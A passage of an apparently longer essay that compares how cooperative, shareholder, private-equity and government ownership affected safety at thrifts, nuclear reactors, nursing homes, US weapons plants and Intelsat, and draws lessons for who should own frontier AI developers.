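The cooperatives' most expensive safety measures were at nuclear plants, and regulators required them. After Three Mile Island, every owner had to meet the new rules or abandon its plant, so the cooperatives' record is weak evidence of what members would do voluntarily. Members paid at first through higher electricity bills. Where commissions refused further increases, federal taxpayers paid the rest. Without a lender willing to lose billions, members would have had to choose between higher bills and a half-finished plant.

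Cooperative ownership is very hard to undo. Nobody can buy a controlling stake, because members have one vote each and no shares to sell, and Tennessee law forbids electric cooperatives to merge with investor-owned utilities. Jeter and colleagues consider this a defect and want to open cooperatives to takeovers so that bad managers will fear for their jobs. A safety promise might benefit from an owner that nobody can buy out, a protection Ben & Jerry's lacked. But managers safe from takeover could also drop the promise themselves, and few members would notice.

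## Savings banks, nuclear plants and nursing homes: what stronger profit incentives did to risk

Electric cooperatives almost never pass to other owners, so their record can't show what happens to safety when investors replace customers as owners. In three other American industries, many firms got new owners with more to gain from profit, while similar firms kept their old ones. Shareholders replaced depositors as the owners of many savings banks in the 1980s. From 1999, utilities sold nuclear reactors to companies whose revenue depended on the market price of electricity. Private-equity funds, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and sell them a few years later, bought nursing homes. The savings banks took bigger risks and the nursing homes' patients died more often, but the reactors ran for more of the year and seem to have been no less safe.

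Economists call comparisons like these natural experiments, because events rather than researchers sorted the firms into groups. The usual method is to compare how much each group changed. If fires fell by five a year at reactors that were sold and by three at the others, economists attribute the difference of two to the sale. This can mislead if the new owners picked firms that were about to change anyway, a problem that affects all the studies below to some degree.

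### Gambling with an insurer's money

Risk-shifting happens when owners keep the gains from a gamble while other people bear part of the loss. Suppose a savings bank will owe its depositors $100 million at the end of the year. It can make safe home loans, which will then be worth $103 million, or it can lend to property developers. The developer loans will be worth $120 million if the market rises and $70 million if it falls, with equal probability. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

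| Loans | Owners' profit, good year | Owners' profit, bad year | Owners' average profit | Deposit insurer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Risky | 20 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

The risky loans are worth $95 million on average, $8 million less than the safe ones. The owners still prefer the risky loans because these more than triple their expected profit, while the insurer covers the $30 million shortfall in a bad year. In the United States the insurer is a government agency. Depositors get their money back either way, so they have no reason to withdraw it or ask for more interest.

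The owners would choose the safe loans if they had enough of their own money in the bank. If they had put in another $30 million, the bank would owe depositors only $70 million, and the owners would average $33 million from the safe loans and $25 million from the risky ones. A salaried manager with no shares would also choose the safe loans, because she would get none of the $20 million and could lose her job in the bad year.

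### When savings banks sold shares

Savings banks and savings and loan associations, together called thrifts, mostly take deposits and lend the money to people buying houses. Many are mutuals, owned by their depositors. In *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025) explain that the industry suits a comparison of ownership forms because mutual thrifts and thrifts with shareholders operate under the same regulations and differ only in who governs them and how easily they can raise capital.

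Thrifts had made decades-long loans at low fixed rates, and many became insolvent when interest rates rose steeply around 1980. Their regulator couldn't afford to close them all, so it let many stay open and encouraged mutuals to convert, which raised new money through the sale of shares. A thrift with no capital left is an extreme version of the invented bank, because its owners have nothing more to lose. Kroszner and Strahan, cited by Balla and colleagues, found that insolvent and nearly insolvent thrifts paid dividends instead of keeping the money to cover losses. The crisis eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

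*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that thrifts owned by shareholders had more variable profits than mutual thrifts from 1982 to 1988. Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership moved more of their money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable too. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) followed two thrifts that were very similar before 1983. One sold shares, only then adopted a riskier strategy, and failed. Its controlling shareholders, who had chosen that strategy, still did reasonably well because the thrift had made large payments to them beforehand.

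In an earlier study covering 1981 to 1989, Cordell, Mac Donald and Wohar also found more risk at thrifts with shareholders. Among converted thrifts, however, they found the added risk at those that had converted before 1980, when regulators placed fewer restrictions on managers after a conversion. The later restrictions may therefore have limited risk. But Esty, using different measures of risk, found an increase after conversions in the 1980s, so the question is unsettled.

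This evidence doesn't prove that selling shares caused the gambling, because managers who already wanted to take risks had the most reason to convert. More risk may also be a good thing. Simons (1992), a study of New England conversions, describes the economist Ronald Masulis's argument that managers of mutuals turn down profitable projects because they gain nothing from taking risks. On that view, a thrift that takes more risk after conversion is better run. In the 1960s, when hardly any thrifts failed, economists mostly worried that the managers of mutuals were overpaid and inefficient.

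Balla and colleagues looked again at thrift failures after the housing crash of 2007, using 1,160 thrifts that had less than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Over the next seven years, 2.3 per cent of the mutuals failed, compared with 11.5 per cent of the thrifts with shareholders. The gap was smaller but still present after they controlled for each thrift's capital, earnings and loans and for the severity of its state's downturn. Their model predicts a failure rate of about 2.5 per cent for an otherwise average thrift, and having shareholders would add 1.9 percentage points.

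Loans to builders and land developers predicted failure, but ordinary home mortgages did not, even though this was a housing crisis. During the boom years of 2001 to 2006, mutuals increased the share of their assets in builders' loans by about 1.8 percentage points less than other thrifts did. Mutuals also grew more slowly and relied less on deposits from brokers, another sign of caution. Their cushions against losses no longer differed from those of other thrifts after a correction for thrifts that had disappeared before 2006. Even with that exception, the result fits Esty's closely, although it comes from two decades later and under different rules.

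Mutuals, like cooperatives, can't sell shares to raise capital. But since 1987 American law has let a mutual put its thrift under a holding company, sell a minority of the shares to investors and leave control with the depositors. Of 67 thrifts with minority outside shareholders in 2006, one failed. These thrifts had grown faster than other mutuals, had less capital and lent more to builders, so the investors may have had some influence. But they were more cautious than thrifts that investors controlled. This is limited, indirect evidence that a firm can take investors' money without taking on all of their appetite for risk, as Anthropic and OpenAI both hope to do.

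### Reactors that had to earn their living

For about forty years, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States. A state commission set the price of electricity to cover the utility's costs and provide a profit on the capital it had prudently invested. The utility earned that profit however efficiently it ran the plant, as Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom*. When a reactor broke down, the utility burned more coal or gas and its customers paid for the fuel.

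From the late 1990s many states opened wholesale electricity to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. These companies earned the market price for the power they produced and nothing while a reactor was idle. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, estimates the profit from one more hour of operation at a typical plant to be about $120,000. At that rate, a month's shutdown would cost the owner about $86 million, and a year's more than $1 billion.

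Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that output at the sold reactors rose by about 10 per cent, mainly because shutdowns became shorter. They used forty years of monthly data on every reactor and compared each with its own past, which controls for fixed differences such as design and size. They estimated the national trend from the reactors that utilities kept. These are an imperfect comparison group because, as Davis and Wolfram note, two-thirds of them were in the South, while most of the sold reactors were in the Northeast and Midwest.

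Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether sold reactors, which produced more power with fewer days of maintenance, became less safe. She compared them with unsold reactors on several measures, including emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Her explanation is that the faults that endanger the public also stop the reactor, so an owner who loses money when the reactor stops has a reason to maintain it well.

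Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they saw as errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) published a reply. The claim that the sales made reactors safer is therefore shaky, but the claim that they did no visible harm has held up better. The second claim matters more here because critics of the sales had expected harm.

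Neither study could measure the risk of a catastrophe. If a new owner's cost-cutting raised each reactor's annual chance of a serious accident from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, 48 such reactors would still have about a 60 per cent chance of running for ten years without one, so a tenfold increase in the danger could easily go unseen. Hausman assumes that small faults and disasters tend to go together. Blandford and May similarly urge the industry to study minor incidents because they may foreshadow larger ones. This assumption is reasonable, but an owner could become very good at avoiding the faults that interrupt production and remain careless about those that don't.

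### Inspectors and rival engineers

Hausman warns that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant. Without one, a worn pipe costs the owner nothing until it bursts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, keeps at least two inspectors based at each plant. They can go anywhere on the site at any time, and the agency moves them after some years so they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

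The industry also inspects itself. After a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes engineers who work for other owners. The team spends weeks watching people work and then grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their rivals did, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

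Owners agreed to this partly because one company's accident would be expensive for all of them. The public might turn against all reactors, and the regulator would write new rules for all of them, as it did after 1979. The federal Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also requires each reactor's owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion. The law limits liability beyond that, so the public would still bear most of the cost of a very large accident.

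The two kinds of inspection worked together at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute then told the utility's board that management was to blame, and the company's top executives left. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

In late 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. The cost of shutting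 down a reactor gives its owner a reason to prevent faults, but it also gives the owner and the regulator a reason to delay looking for them.

Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2014* (2015), part of an annual series that also criticizes the agency, accepts that there is much truth in the NRC's claim to be the gold standard of nuclear regulation. That may not last. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within eighteen months. Hausman wrote that her result might not hold if safety regulation became less stringent, or for reactors close to retirement, whose owners have few future profits to protect.

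### Nursing homes and the 11 per cent

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity funds bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The other homes also had profit-seeking owners, so the study compares ordinary for-profit owners with owners who want a large gain soon. A fund's managers usually sell within three to seven years and typically keep a fifth of the profit, and the nursing home itself owes the debt used to buy it.

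The researchers followed 4.2 million short-stay patients, often recovering from an operation, on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. About one in six died during the stay or in the ninety days after it. Comparing homes before and after their sale showed an increase in this death rate of only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 per cent. But the funds' homes had begun to admit healthier patients, who cost less to look after, and that hid some of the harm.

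To get around this, the researchers used the distance between patients and nursing homes. Patients tend to choose a nursing home nearby, and half of them went to one within about five miles. People who live near a fund's home are therefore more likely to go there, for reasons unrelated to their health. Among the half of patients who lived closer to a fund's home, 24 per cent went to one, compared with 4 per cent of the other half, and the two halves were nearly identical in age, sex and illness. Using only the differences that came from distance, the researchers found that going to a fund's home raised the chance of dying by about 2 percentage points, or 11 per cent. Over twelve years that amounts to about 22,500 extra deaths. The version Gupta and colleagues published in a finance journal in 2024 has the same 11 per cent increase.

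After a sale, nursing assistants and practical nurses, who wash patients, help them walk and notice infections, spent nearly 3 per cent less time with each patient. Registered nurses' hours, which the government watches more closely, rose by about 10 per cent from a low base. Patients were less mobile and in more pain, and the bill to Medicare rose by 8 per cent. Interest payments more than tripled. The researchers estimate that the loss of staff would explain only about 0.25 percentage points of the increase in the death rate, roughly an eighth, so most of the increase is still unexplained.

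Other studies found less harm from fund ownership. A study of five chains in Ohio used a similar distance method and found little sign of worse care, though it did not examine deaths. Another found that funds increased nursing hours where homes had many competitors and cut them where they had few. During the Covid pandemic, fund-owned homes did as well as others or better. Some patients in the 11 per cent study also did no worse in a fund's home, and those least inclined to go to one may have done slightly better. The funds also chose which homes to buy, so the 11 per cent figure may not apply to homes they did not buy.

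HCR ManorCare, one of the largest deals in the data, shows how a buyer can do acceptably while the business fails. The Carlyle Group paid about $6.3 billion for the chain in 2007, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed, and sold the buildings four years later for $6.1 billion. On those figures, the sale could have repaid the debt and returned most of Carlyle's own money. The chain then had to rent the homes it used to own, couldn't keep up the payments, and went into bankruptcy in 2018. The outcome resembles that of the failed thrift Esty studied, except that residents, rather than the deposit insurer, bore the risk of failure.

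Residents had little power to object. Many have dementia, few can compare homes, and government programmes provide about three-quarters of the average home's revenue at a daily rate that doesn't depend on quality. The government publishes star ratings, but earlier research found that patients hardly respond to them. Constantine Yannelis, one of Gupta's co-authors, said in the Quartz article *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that homes had little incentive to give better care or even to keep people alive. This contract failure leads some families to prefer a nonprofit home.

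### Who paid when things went wrong

| | Who bore the loss from a failure | Who could see trouble coming, and what they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifts | Mostly the deposit insurer, and so taxpayers | Regulators, who lacked the money to close insolvent thrifts |
| Reactors | The owner first, then other owners, then the public | Resident inspectors and visiting engineers, who could get a plant shut |
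| Nursing homes | Residents and their families | Government raters, whose ratings few patients used |

In the table, stronger profit incentives seem to make owners more careful about losses they bear themselves and less careful about losses that others bear. Two details in the studies support this. In the nursing-home data, the fall in ratings came entirely from homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, where good care did least to bring in money. Thrifts with more capital failed less often.

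A rival explanation is that the three industries got different kinds of owner. The companies that bought reactors expected to run them for decades. Private-equity funds planned to sell the nursing homes within a few years and loaded them with debt, and the decline in care was concentrated in homes with heavier debts. If short holding periods and debt caused the decline, the nursing-home result is weaker evidence about shareholders in general. It would still be a warning for AI developers, because their long contracts for computing power require quarterly payments, much as loans do. Three industries are too few to separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

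### Which AI harms fit which case

An outage is the AI harm most like a reactor shutdown. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $7.7 million an hour. An hour offline costs less than that, because subscribers don't get refunds for short outages, but any owner would pay a good deal to prevent it. A leak of customers' data also costs the owner money, because businesses that lose confidence in a developer can move to another. Profit-seeking owners are probably better at preventing outages and leaks than a government department or a charity.

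Harm to vulnerable users resembles the nursing home case more closely. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night can't judge whether it is good for him, and may use it more as it becomes worse for him. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI about users' deaths in 2025 were acting for people in roughly his position. Owners under pressure to raise usage quickly would have the most reason to neglect these users.

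Catastrophic misuse of AI most resembles the savings bank case, because most of the loss falls on strangers. A reactor stops earning money when it breaks down, but a model that helps a criminal goes on earning money from its other users. The savings banks at least had an insurer that charged premiums, examined their books and could in principle close them. No agency insures the public against AI accidents, and developers have no common fund like the one that reactor owners must pay into.

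Limited liability matters less for the largest developers than for the $20 billion developer in the example, because they are now worth much more. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could pay for a $100 billion accident and survive. If courts made it pay in full, a delay that cut the chance of such an accident by one percentage point would save its owners an expected $1 billion, twice what the delay cost in the example. Owners would still shift risk onto others for accidents that cost more than the company is worth, and for those that victims can't trace to a particular model. A developer close to running out of money would be in the same position as the insolvent thrifts, and its owners would be better off gambling on a quick release.

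Some precautions protect both the developer and the public. Thieves who copied a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, would take the company's most valuable asset and could also remove the model's safeguards. Owners therefore have a commercial reason to pay for security, though probably not for as much as the public would want. They have less commercial reason to test whether a model could help someone make a virus, because testing can delay a release by weeks and customers would hardly notice if a developer skipped it.

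## Intelsat and the US nuclear weapons plants: governments as owners

Unlike most owners, a government answers to many of the third parties an AI accident would hurt. It can also raise tens of billions of dollars through taxes and borrowing without giving any investor a vote. A government therefore seems a natural owner for a developer with costly safety commitments.

Governments have a mixed record as owners of dangerous or expensive technology. The US government owned the plants that made its nuclear weapons, and for about forty years it put output ahead of safety. Intelsat, a satellite network owned by governments and national telephone bodies, did better, but its work was far less dangerous.

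### What a contract leaves out

A government can employ people to provide a service or pay a company to do it. The choice matters mainly because a contract for a complicated service can never cover everything that matters. A prison contract can specify the meals and the number of guards, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, build a model around those gaps. A manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, and effort *i* into improvements worth *β(i)*. Each unit of effort costs her one dollar. Courts can't verify the results, so the original contract can neither reward nor forbid them, and the owner of the building decides how to run it. A private owner-manager can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving, but she must bargain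 with the government to be paid for an improvement, and she gets half its value. A public manager needs the government's consent for both and gets at most half of the net gain. She gets less if the government could replace her and still realize part of that gain. The fraction *λ* is the share it would lose without her.

Each manager works until another unit of effort no longer pays:

$$\begin{aligned}
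\text{best for society:}\quad & c'(e)-b'(e)=1, && \beta'(i)=1\\
\text{private owner:}\quad & c'(e)=1, && \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta'(i)=1\\
\text{public manager:}\quad & \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left[c'(e)-b'(e)\right]=1, && \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\beta'(i)=1
\end{aligned}$$

The private owner ignores *b'(e)*, the damage from a little more cost-cutting, and so cuts costs too much. The public manager takes the damage into account but has only a weak incentive to improve anything.

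Suppose a cost cut requires effort worth $6 million, saves $10 million and does $5 million of damage, while an improvement requires effort worth $3 million and is worth $7 million. A private owner makes both changes, because she gains $4 million from the cut and her half of the improvement's value, $3.5 million, exceeds the effort it requires. Society loses $1 million on the cut and gains $4 million on the improvement. A public manager with a *λ* of one half gets a quarter of any net gain, which is less than the effort either change requires, so she makes neither. Private ownership is better by $3 million. If the cut did $9 million of damage, society would lose $5 million on it, and public ownership would be better by $1 million.

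Hart and colleagues conclude that governments can safely pay companies to collect rubbish but should probably run prisons themselves. They favour private companies for making weapons, because the buyer can test whether a weapon works and new ideas matter a lot. They would keep the armed forces public, since a company that owned the nuclear arsenal could refuse to hand it over in an emergency unless the government paid more. A government can dismiss a general it distrusts, but it could dismiss a company only after the company broke its contract. An American appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2026, when it treated Anthropic's influence over its own models as a security risk to the Pentagon.

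Hart and colleagues' model doesn't settle who should own a frontier AI developer. A buyer can test what an AI system does well but can't list every precaution its developer should take, and innovation is valuable. Hart and colleagues also found no clear answer for schools, which have much the same mix of features.

The basic model also assumes an official who wants whatever is best for society. A public manager needs the official's approval to lower quality, but this protects people only if the official cares about them. Suppose he counts only 3 of the 9 in damage. He then values the cut at 7, which is more than the 6 of effort, so he will pay the manager to make it. Hart and colleagues do consider officials who privatize too much because they are corrupt, and officials who privatize too little because they court public-sector unions. The officials in charge of the weapons plants had a different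 fault, which was haste.

### Bombs before safety

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent $2.2 billion during the Second World War, or roughly $40 billion in today's money. The government owned the factories, and companies such as Du Pont and Union Carbide ran them. *Closing the Circle* (Gosling and Fehner, 1994), a history by two Energy Department historians, describes how the project set its own safety standards, which health departments would normally have reviewed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, let each person know only what their job required. This rule protected the secret but made it harder for sites to learn about hazards from one another.

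Groves's managers cared about safety. They chose remote sites, shielded workers from radiation and tested the air and water. They cared less about waste because it would not hurt anybody soon. At Hanford, in Washington State, Du Pont put the most radioactive liquid waste into underground tanks as a stopgap, and the government agreed to take responsibility for the waste. The tanks still held almost 57 million gallons of it in 1991, according to GAO's *Managing the Environmental Cleanup of DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1991).

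Production grew after the war. Between 1947 and 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that had taken over the plants, began building five more reactors at Hanford and five in South Carolina. It also built Rocky Flats, near Denver, which shaped plutonium into triggers for nuclear weapons. Until 1955 the public knew Rocky Flats only as an "atomic plant". The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History* says the plant discovered in 1959 that drums were leaking radioactive waste onto an open field but did not admit it until 1970, when wind spread contaminated soil across the Denver area.

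Dow Chemical ran Rocky Flats until 1975, and Rockwell International ran it until 1989. The government reimbursed their costs, paid them a profit based on its rating of their performance, and protected them from most financial risks. In the Hart model, contractors who can't keep what they save have no reason to skimp on safety. These contractors neglected it anyway, largely because the government wanted output. Rezendes (1990), GAO's director of energy issues, told Congress in *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex* that the Energy Department had paid some contractors substantial bonuses despite serious safety problems at their plants. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had shown that strong incentives for one goal can lead people to neglect others, which fits the weapons plants better than a theory about cost-cutting does.

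### The FBI visits Rocky Flats

The Energy Department inherited the plants in 1977 and continued to regulate itself. High Country News' *Workers need protection* describes it as the only federal agency exempt from the government's workplace-safety inspections. In 1984 an environmental group won a lawsuit that gave the Environmental Protection Agency a role in overseeing the plants, but the department kept control of nuclear safety, according to Resources' *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Weapons Complex*. The department's own staff had appraised safety at Rocky Flats three times since 1986, and GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) counted 230 recommendations from those appraisals. Many were about poor management attention and weak protection against radiation and fire.

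In June 1989 an FBI agent, Jon Lipsky, arrived at Rocky Flats for what its staff thought was a briefing on ecoterrorism, while dozens of investigators waited to raid the plant (Young, 2026, *Fifty for 150*). That September Rockwell, the plant's operator, sued the government, complaining that its Energy Department contract required it to dispose of waste in ways that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department considered illegal (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*, 1989).

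Rockwell signed a plea agreement in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine, which a congressional panel thought too lenient. A grand jury had accused the Energy Department of conspiring with Rockwell to break environmental laws, but prosecutors charged no department officials. Dow and Rockwell later agreed to pay the plant's neighbours $375 million. Courthouse News noted that the government might pay part of that too.

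Rezendes reported that by March 1990 the weapons complex was "virtually shut-down". It had 17 major sites, about 80,000 staff and almost no ability to make new nuclear material. Repairing and cleaning it up might cost $155 billion, or 18 years of its budget at the time. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1995) estimated that the clean-up alone could cost up to $1 trillion.

This halt was much longer and more expensive than any an AI developer has made for safety, so a government evidently can pay for one. But it took four decades and pressure from lawsuits, Congress and the FBI, and it came just as the Cold War was ending, when the country had the least need for new warheads. In 1988 Congress had also created an independent board to inspect the plants, but the board could only make recommendations, whereas the regulator of commercial reactors can order one to close. Even so, GAO found in 1994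 that stronger oversight inside and outside the department had improved safety.

The department had once estimated that cleaning up Rocky Flats would cost more than $36 billion and take 65 years. In 2000 it gave its contractor, Kaiser-Hill, a target date, a target cost and strong incentives to meet them safely. Kaiser-Hill declared the job finished in October 2005, and the whole clean-up cost about $7 billion. This fits the Hart model, because the department could specify a clean-up much more exactly than the safe running of a plutonium plant.

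### Whether public owners break more rules

The weapons plants may be a special case, because few public agencies handle plutonium in secret during an arms race. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same environmental laws. They expected the public ones to comply less well. If a city water system needs a new filter, for example, its manager must persuade politicians to raise prices. If she breaks the rules instead, a regulator will hesitate to fine the utility, because the public would pay the fine, and can hardly close the city's only water supply.

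An agency can also ask for the rules to change. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that runs dams and power stations, was barred by the Endangered Species Act from finishing a dam. It lost in court and then got an exemption from Congress.

Konisky and Teodoro used records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for differences between states and years, conditions in the surrounding county, and facilities' past violations.

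| What they measured | Government-owned facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9 per cent more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violations | 20 per cent more likely |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14 per cent more |
| Water utilities: testing and reporting violations | 29 per cent more |
| Power plants and hospitals: fined after a violation | 20 per cent less likely |
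| Water utilities: formal action after a violation | 3 per cent less likely |

The differences in violations are smaller than they look. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke an air-pollution rule in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The 3 per cent difference in formal action against water utilities was not significant either. Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatization, because privatization can make a service less accountable (Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, 2015).

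In a later study, described in the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson followed 728 private and 1,787 government facilities that discharge wastewater. City sewage plants exceeded their pollution limits more often than private facilities but reported more reliably. Other government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, exceeded their limits less often. Punishment reduced later violations at government facilities but had no measurable effect on private ones, the opposite of what one would expect from Konisky and Teodoro's theory. If that is right, an independent regulator could do a good deal to keep a government-owned AI developer careful, provided the government let the regulator punish one of the government's own agencies. The weapons plants had no such regulator for most of their history.

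### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the American telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite network. This would probably have been the fastest way to build an international system, but it would have served mainly rich countries, where most of the calls were. The US government also wanted to cover the developing world, partly to win influence there ahead of the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries. The president chose three of its fifteen directors.

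In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat to own the satellite system. Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, describes the terms in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members put in capital, paid for the service they used, earned a return on their investment and got free access to the technology. COMSAT represented the United States and managed the satellites. It raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money, by selling shares to American telephone companies and the public. Anthropic's sale raised about forty times as much. Investors wanted more shares than COMSAT had to sell.

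Intelsat was publicly owned, because its members were governments and, mostly, state telephone bodies. It was also a cooperative, because those members were its customers and their votes depended on how much international telephone traffic they had. Hansmann's account explains why customers would want to own such a system. A small country that relied on an American company for its overseas calls would have had to pay whatever the company charged.

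The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes in Intelsat and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent, so it could block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, 8.5 per cent from other members was enough for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

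If an AI project used the 12.5 per cent rule to decide whether to release a model, the United States could block any release by itself. The other members, with 39.9 per cent of the votes, could block a release that the United States wanted only if more than about two-thirds of their votes were against it. This would be a real check, although a determined American government could probably find the few allies it needed.

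The Americans got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no country could have more than 40 per cent of the votes, and COMSAT gave up managing the system by 1979.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Domestic satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its rules did not let it charge poor countries more than rich ones, so each price cut on a busy route also lowered prices for places that no competitor wanted to serve. Rich members lost interest in keeping this expensive promise once they had other suppliers and the Cold War was over. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into an ordinary company and left a small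 treaty body to check that it kept serving poor countries. Private-equity funds bought the company in 2005 and added heavily to its debt, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

### Five questions for Intelsat and the weapons plants

| Question | Intelsat | US weapons plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the capital, and what control did they get? | Member states and their telephone bodies, with votes according to use; private shareholders paid for the American part | Taxpayers, through Congress; the contractors bore little risk |
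| Who could replace the decision-makers? | The members, who took over management from COMSAT in the 1970s | The president, who appoints the energy secretary; the department chose the contractors |
| What costly choice arose? | Whether to serve poor countries at the same price as rich ones | Whether to slow production to protect workers and neighbours |
| Did the owner pay the cost? | Yes, until competitors took the most profitable routes | Hardly, until outsiders forced it to in the late 1980s |
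| Who could undo the arrangement? | The members, who did so in 2001 | Congress and the president |

The last row is a particular weakness of public ownership. A private company can lobby for a weaker law, but a government that owns a developer also writes the laws that apply to it. A national safety rule for a public developer therefore needs protection from the owner, perhaps through the courts or a treaty.

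### Three models for a public AI developer

Proposals for a public AI developer usually borrow the name of an earlier project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. That goal is a poor basis for a safety commitment, because it gives the project the same priority that the weapons plants had. Such a project would probably also be secret, which would make it harder to protest against. Google's engineers could protest against Project Maven because they could find out about it, but people living near Rocky Flats did not learn about the leaking drums for eleven years.

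A "CERN for AI" would be modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states pay according to national income and have one vote each. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European version that would concentrate on trustworthy AI and cost about €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is close to the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, but Alphabet alone expects to invest more than four times as much in 2026. A laboratory on that budget could do useful safety research, but it would struggle to train models as capable as the companies' own, so it would seldom face an expensive decision about releasing one.

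Forethought's study recommends Intelsat as a further model, without claiming that it is better than the others or that the world should have an international project. The philosopher Will MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found it, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Members would ban training frontier models anywhere else, and would share control of the project's computers and the models' weights. Sharing control of the computers might be the strongest safeguard in the plan, because a government that wanted to ignore a vote would also need equipment in other countries.

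An international owner would also take more of the harm into account. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost the developer $500 million and spared the world $1 billion in expected damage. Suppose this damage would fall on countries in proportion to the size of their economies. The United States has about 26 per cent of the world economy by Bostrom's figures, so if the US government were the sole owner, it would lose $500 million and save its citizens $260 million. With 52 per cent of MacAskill's project, it would lose $260 million and save $260 million. If the other members were the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia, which together have roughly 28 per cent of the world economy, they would lose $240 million and save $280 million. The allies would favour the delay, and the United States would break even. However, a government may value being first far more than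 $260 million.

### What governments own now

In mid-2025 Bostrom knew of no national government running a frontier AI project. Abu Dhabi's state-owned Technology Innovation Institute trains its own Falcon models, but on a smaller scale than the leading companies. Governments have otherwise mostly bought minority stakes. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI. None of these investors can choose either company's directors.

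China has a more direct stake. Its state AI fund put 980 million yuan (roughly $140 million) directly into DeepSeek, about 0.6 per cent of what the company raised in its two rounds in 2026. Alphabet's planned capital spending for the year amounts to $140 million about every seven hours.

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, and even a government that bought every Class A share could not outvote the founders and the Trust. To own the company outright, it would have to negotiate with them or pass a law to take it over. Governments can influence developers much more cheaply as regulators, customers and lenders, which may be why so few have tried to own one.

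### Whether the race ends or moves

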